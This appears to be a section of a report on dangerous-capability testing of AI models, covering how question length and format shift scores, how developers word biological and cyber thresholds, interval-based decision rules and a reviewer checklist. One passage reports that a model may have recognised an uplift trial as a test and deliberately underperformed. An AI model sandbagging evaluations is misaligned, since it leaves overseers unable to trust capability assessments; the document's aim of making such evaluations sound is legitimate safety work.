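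Suppose that two models, E and F, both give the right advice on a harmless laboratory task 80% of the time. Novices understand 90% of E's explanations but only 30% of F's, which read like notes between specialists. If novices can carry out a quarter of the advice they understand, 18% succeed with E and 6% with F. A short-answer test would score both models at 80% and would not show the threefold difference in how much they help novices. For a trained biologist, who would understand either model, the difference would nearly disappear. Whether clear writing counts as a side demand therefore depends on which users the developer is worried about.

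Corrections that make sense for a knowledge test can make a test of how well a model helps novices less accurate. Model E's answers may be longer because it defines terms and warns of common mistakes. Controlling for length would lower its score for this, and deleting every sentence that earns no rubric points would remove the parts a novice needs most. Simplifying the questions could also make the results misleading, since making sense of a confused question is part of helping a novice.

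Giving marks for clarity is also a poor solution, because a judge may reward a confident, well-organised answer that is wrong, and a novice is unlikely to spot the error. It is better to score knowledge separately, using short answers that experts can check, and to measure helpfulness by whether novices succeed at harmless tasks with the model's advice. The laboratory trial measures helpfulness this way, though its results also depend on the participants' skill at using models.

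### Attacks on computer networks

This difficulty affects cyber tests much less because people attack computers largely by reading and writing text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses simulated networks known as cyber ranges. An agent starts at one point and has to reach a target by finding weaknesses and moving from machine to machine. It reads files, error messages and command output, and types further commands. A human attacker would do much the same, so a model that fails because it overlooks one line in a long log has failed at part of the real task.

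When an agent attacks a test network, the result is easier to interpret than a written plan. Testers can check whether the agent reached the target, without asking a judge whether its description of an attack sounds convincing. The agent's output affects the network directly, with no manual step such as pipetting in between.

Hacking evaluations can still test unrelated skills. A multiple-choice quiz about hacking has the same weaknesses as one about biology, and requiring a report at the end of an attack would test a skill that the attack doesn't need. A cyber range, which is a simulated network for practicing attacks, can also be too easy, for example if nobody is defending the network.

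A cyber range should score whether an agent can complete a long chain of steps, as a bookkeeping test should, because an attacker has to complete one too. But attackers can often try again after a mistake, so a range that ends the run at the first error would make the agent look less dangerous than it is.

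## Setting and checking a dangerous-capability threshold

A developer has to decide whether a new model has reached a threshold, even though the tests leave out parts of the real task. The decision depends on both the scores and how the developer words the threshold.

### How three developers word their thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the policies that were in force at three leading companies in mid-2026. In shortened form, the thresholds are:

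| Policy | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed groups to cause far more damage than COVID-19 | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole engineering process itself | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities. Critical: does this against many hardened real-world systems without human help |
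| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these definitions contains a test score. OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concern how much extra harm would result, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

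Anthropic's policy calls for "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't name in advance the tests that would show a model has passed a biological threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the document that reports a model's safety tests), Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It also acknowledged that the upper threshold, read literally, would already cover Opus 4.7 and many other models. Anthropic rejected that reading because it did not match the risk the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. A more accurate test could not have settled this, because the doubt was about what the threshold means.

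*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports how developers had assessed several models against their risk thresholds by July 2026. Anthropic applied the safeguards for its lower biological threshold to Claude Opus 4.8 but judged that the model had not reached the upper one. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for both biological and cyber risks. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its biological threshold, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier alert level.

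### What test scores contribute

The companies weigh benchmark scores together with uplift trials and experts' opinions. Anterola and colleagues collected these results, with approximate scores for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT):

| Model | VCT score | Other evidence | Decision on biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35% | Written plans scored 1.82 times as high with the model's help | Lower threshold treated as reached, as a precaution |
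| GPT-5 | 41% | Experts tried to draw out dangerous help | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | Written plans scored 1.97 times as high | Lower threshold kept |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | OpenAI called the uplift "modest" | High kept |

OpenAI left GPT-5.5 in the same category as GPT-5 despite its higher VCT score. The score helped show that a danger was plausible, but no particular score triggered the decision.

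The uplift trials came closer to a numerical rule. Anthropic had set a warning level at a ratio of 2 before the trial, and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The ratio would have been 2 if the group using the model had scored 1.5% higher. Participants submitted written protocols, so a grader with a slight preference for longer answers could have produced that difference, though there is no evidence that this happened. The trials were also small, and Anthropic published the ratios without uncertainty intervals, so random variation could have moved the result across the warning level too.

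The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised the trial as a test and performed below its ability, which is another reason a score can be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this problem more generally and notes that companies and governments base release decisions partly on evaluations whose validity is hard to judge.

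### When a written test supplies the number

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) bases a limit directly on experts' test scores. It assesses 18 models against "yellow lines", which are early warnings that stronger safeguards are needed, and "red lines", at which developers should suspend development or release.

The yellow line for troubleshooting laboratory procedures comes from two tests. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to identify a planted error, and a model judge grades the answer. ProtocolQA, the set of protocol questions from LAB-Bench, is multiple-choice. Experts scored 38.4% and 79.0%, so their average error rate was

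(61.6 + 21.0) / 2 = 41.3%.

A model crosses the line if its average error rate is lower than that. The published scores give these averages:

| Test-taker | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 38.4% | 79.0% | 41.3% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 44.6% | 63.9% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0% | 69.4% | 46.8% |
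| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 51.1% |

None of the models crossed the threshold, but the average hides large differences between the tests. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the experts on BioLP-Bench and trailed them by 14 points on ProtocolQA. DeepSeek-R1 almost matched the experts on ProtocolQA but got little more than half their score on BioLP-Bench. The answer format may explain part of this, although the tests also use different questions.

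A modest change in one score could have changed whether a model reached the threshold. o4-mini would have reached it by scoring 72.3% on ProtocolQA. Claude Sonnet 4 might have crossed it with extended reasoning, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ProtocolQA score from 63.0% to 73.2%. The same gain would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average error rate to about 40.7%. This is only an illustration, because models don't all gain equally from reasoning. But Shanghai AI Lab warned that it had made limited efforts to draw out the models' abilities, and thought that more effort might already have taken some of them across the threshold.

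The lab's yellow line for hazardous biological knowledge is harder to interpret because it combines knowledge with refusals. It averages the experts' error rate on WMDP, an assumed expert error rate of 20% on predicting whether proteins are toxic, and a target refusal rate of 80% on each of two sets of harmful requests:

(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4 ≈ 55%.

A model scores worse on this scale if it answers more knowledge questions correctly or refuses fewer requests. If the toxicity questions are yes-or-no, a model that guesses at random on both knowledge tests and never refuses would score about (75 + 50 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 31%, well past the line, without knowing anything dangerous. Such a limit might help decide whether a model needs better safeguards, but it does not measure dangerous ability. The lab calls its limits preliminary and says setting useful ones requires a detailed study of the threats.

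### How rarely limits are numerical

Most companies have no numerical capability threshold to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, because they relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10% for numerical limits on safeguards, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

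OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is an exception. It is met when a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months, although someone still has to decide what counts as a generation.

The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement. They cover only written commitments, so a company may do more than its policy promises. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write one of the policies. But outsiders can check the central finding by looking for numbers in the policies.

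Anterola and colleagues propose a shared numerical minimum for cyber risk, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The agent gets 100 million tokens, and a developer would add safeguards if the agent's rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero. In ten attempts each, GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview six times. Several models from the preceding months never did. OpenAI had already added safeguards for GPT-5.5 under its own threshold, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed minimum would have applied equally to both models.

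The rule lets one lucky attempt decide the result, which it was meant to prevent. The researchers require the lower bound of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for success rates, to be above zero, but any success puts it above zero. With one completion in ten attempts, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%. Requiring a lower bound above 1% would fix this, because it would take at least two completions in ten.

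A model that never completes the attack may also be more capable than it looks. If it fails all ten attempts, the interval for its completion rate still extends to 31%. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, although the rule can show that a model has it. The result also depends on the token limit. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved models' progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

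For biological risk, the researchers found no test that covers the whole process, still has room for higher scores and has support from several organisations. They therefore give only a target for a future rule, based on experts' estimates of uplift at the stages that currently limit attackers. For automated AI research, they propose a more concrete threshold of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They would measure progress with benchmark scores, so side demands in those benchmarks could affect this threshold as well.

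### Human baselines

A limit based on experts' scores also depends on who took the test and under what conditions:

| Test | Expert score | Experts and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | Virologists answering questions in their own specialities, with internet access |
| WMDP, biology part | 60.5% | Two specialists, without outside resources, with up to a week |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | People with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and laboratory experience |

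"Expert level" does not mean the same thing on each test. Two people are also far too few to establish what specialists can do. The choice of baseline hardly matters for WMDP now, though, because all 18 models in Shanghai AI Lab's assessment, including one with only 7 billion parameters, beat the two specialists.

Reading time can lower a human baseline when the test is timed. Suppose that experts have two hours for ten questions, need 12 minutes to solve each one after reading it, and get 60% of the questions they finish right. With long versions of the questions, which take 3 minutes each to read, they finish eight and score 48%. With short versions, which take 1 minute each, they finish nine and score 54%. A model that scores 50% on both versions would beat the experts on the long questions and lose to them on the short ones.

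This error leads to false alarms, because a lower human baseline is easier for a model to exceed. If the long text also lowers the model's score, the two effects may partly cancel out. The remedy is to test people and models on the same versions and to give some experts enough time to finish. A strict time limit makes sense only if the real task has one.

Sometimes the gap is too large for these details to change the result. GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on VCT, so the virologists would have had to more than double their score to match it. Reading time is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The finding that leading models outperform specialists on this test therefore looks secure, though it is not evidence of laboratory skill.

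Other comparisons are unfair for simpler reasons. Reflection tested Beam on the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version of VCT and warned that the result doesn't apply to the complete test. The virologists' 22.1% is from the original test, whose questions often include images, so it isn't a suitable baseline for the text-only questions. Shanghai AI Lab ran four parts of LAB-Bench without the external tools they were designed for. On the part about supplementary material in scientific papers, experts scored 85.0% and the best model scored 37.8%. The missing tools could explain much of that difference.

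METR's time horizons use people's working time instead of their scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. That includes the time they spend reading instructions and other material, so extra text can lengthen a model's horizon.

Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take people 40 minutes after they finish reading the material. If the reading takes people 5 minutes, the model's horizon is 45 minutes. If the same tasks come with 20 minutes of reading, its horizon is 60 minutes, a third longer. This assumes that the extra text doesn't make the model fail more often. If it does, the horizon could be shorter instead.

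Reading should count only if the real job requires it, not if it explains what an experienced employee already knows. Anyone who sets a threshold in hours of human work should therefore state how familiar the people timed were with the project and, where possible, report their reading time separately.

### A limit of 50%

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 50% on a 300-question test. A model answers 138 questions correctly in their long versions (46%) and 162 in their short versions (54%). The table shows the result under each of three possible rules, using 95% intervals.

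| Rule | Long versions: 46% (40.4 to 51.6) | Short versions: 54% (48.4 to 59.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule the model out if its score is below 50% | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Rule it out only if the upper bound is below 50% | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Rule it in only if the lower bound is above 50% | Not ruled in | Not ruled in |

The rule based on the score alone gives different results depending on the length of the questions. The other two rules place the model in an uncertain range whichever versions the developer uses.

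The text may have made a real difference even though the two intervals overlap. If the results split as in the earlier example of 300 pairs, the interval for the 8-point gap runs from 3.6 to 12.4, which excludes zero.

Using the upper bound makes a missed danger less likely, but it does not remove the effect of the text. On a test of this size, the upper bound falls below 50% when a model gets 133 or fewer questions right. A slightly weaker model that scored 42% on the long versions would have an upper bound of 47.6%, and the developer would rule out the dangerous capability. If the short versions raised its score to 50%, the upper bound would be 55.7%, and the developer would no longer rule it out. An 8-point text effect can change the verdict under either rule, but for models in different score ranges.

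Adding more wordy questions makes this worse, because it reduces random error but not the effect of the text. With 3,000 questions, the interval around a score of 46% shrinks to between 44.2% and 47.8%, so even the cautious rule would place the model below the threshold. With the short versions, the interval would be 52.2% to 55.8%, which would place the model above it.

The developer also needs to know where the 50% came from. If it is the experts' score on the long versions, comparing it with the model's score on the short versions would be a mistake, because the experts might score 60% on those.

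### The cost of each mistake

Which rule to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If missing the danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the example, if we treat all true scores as equally likely before the test, the probability that the model's true score is above 50% is about 8% based on the long versions and about 92% based on the short versions. The developer should therefore add safeguards in both cases. If a miss is only five times as bad, the cut-off is about 17%, and the developer should add safeguards based on the short versions but not the long ones.

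For biological weapons, a ratio of 20 may be far too low, but nobody can calculate the ratio precisely. In this example, p is only the chance that the model's true test score is above the limit. The chance that such a model would help someone cause harm is much harder to estimate.

False alarms can do harm too, because broad filters refuse harmless questions from researchers. Marshall and colleagues describe a test set with 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that models should answer. They propose opening some of the refused topics to verified scientists and keeping the most dangerous ones closed. Narrower safeguards of this kind would lower F, so it would make sense to add them on weaker evidence.

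Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, while a missed danger would mostly harm other people. Ho and Berg note that companies may therefore have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find. This is a good reason to fix the decision rule before testing and to let outsiders check it.

### Taking the best score

A developer worried about missing a dangerous capability could test a model in several formats and use its highest score. If the model shows an ability in one reasonable format, a low score in another doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. But the highest of several scores is also likely to be inflated by chance.

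Suppose the developer tests five formats, each with 300 different questions, and adds safeguards if a model's best score is at least 50%. One model has a true rate of 46% in every format. Another has a true rate of 54% in one format and 46% in the other four, where side demands lower it.

| Policy | Model at 46% in every format: false alarm | Model at 54% in one format: caught |
|---|---|---|
| Test one format chosen at random | 9% | 26% |
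| Use the best of five | 38% | 95% |
| Choose the best of five, then require 50% again on 300 new questions | 3.5% | 83% |

Taking the best score catches the second model far more often, but it raises the chance of a false alarm for the first from 9% to 38%. Retesting the best format on new questions removes most of the luck but misses the second model more often. When a miss would be catastrophic, the developer could reasonably accept the extra false alarms and skip the retest. If the formats use the same questions, their scores will rise and fall together somewhat, so luck will have less effect.

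Using upper bounds avoids part of the problem. If the developer rules a model out only when the upper bound is below 50% in every format, adding formats cannot make the developer more likely to miss a dangerous model, because each format adds a condition the model must meet to be ruled out. But to claim that the model has definitely reached the threshold, the developer has to allow for having chosen the best of several results.

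Retesting does not correct for a format that is too easy. A model that knows 35% of the answers and guesses the rest would average about 51% with four options per question, and it would probably score about the same on new questions. The developer should therefore correct for guessing and exclude formats with clues in the options before choosing the best score. Experts should also answer questions in the same formats, because otherwise the developer would be comparing the model's best score from several formats with the experts' score from one.

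### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have directly measured whether changing the text of a dangerous-capability test moves a model across a developer's threshold. We infer that it could because experiments on ordinary benchmarks show that reading load and answer format can change scores, and developers use scores as part of their evidence about thresholds.

The closest result comes from a study of mathematics, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% on hard problems when they could reason step by step, but their scores diverged sharply when they had to follow set output formats. Two models that look equally able in one format could therefore fall on different sides of a fixed threshold in another. However, the study did not test dangerous capabilities or apply a threshold.

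The inference is strongest for numerical limits like Shanghai AI Lab's, where a small change in a score can by itself change the verdict. It is weaker for the large developers' thresholds, because experts there also consider uplift trials and other evidence, and might reach the same decision even if one score changed. To test the inference directly, a developer could give paired versions of its own questions to a model near a threshold, and have a separate group of experts decide from each set of results.

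### A checklist for a reviewer

A reviewer of a threshold decision can work through these steps in order. The early steps need only documents, and if they reveal a serious problem, the later tests may be pointless.

1. Write down whom the model might help, with what task and compared with which other tools. List the reading and writing that the real task requires.
2. Find the exact wording of the threshold and the rule that connects it to test results. Check that the developer fixed both before testing. If there is no rule, record that the decision rests on expert judgement.
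3. Check the source of any numerical limit. For a human baseline, find out how many people took the test, their expertise, their time limit, their tools and which version of the questions they saw.
4. Check that the model had enough tokens, time to reason and suitable tools. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
5. Run the test with the questions removed to look for clues in the answer options. Correct for guessing and look for leaked questions.
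6. Give the model paired rewrites of a sample of questions, changing the reading load and the answer form separately. Start with any test on which the model is close to the limit.
7. Regrade a sample of long answers after removing filler, and regrade badly formatted answers for their content. Keep explanations that the intended user would need.
8. Apply the decision rule to the original and rewritten versions, using intervals as well as scores. If either version fails to rule the model out, treat it as not ruled out until someone explains the difference.
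9. Ask for the results from every format the developer tried. If a claim that the model has reached the threshold rests on the best one, repeat that format with new questions.
10. Compare the result with evidence that depends less on written answers, such as cyber ranges, working products or trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory tasks.
11. Record the decision, the assumed costs of a miss and a false alarm, and the result that would change it. Repeat the review when the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.
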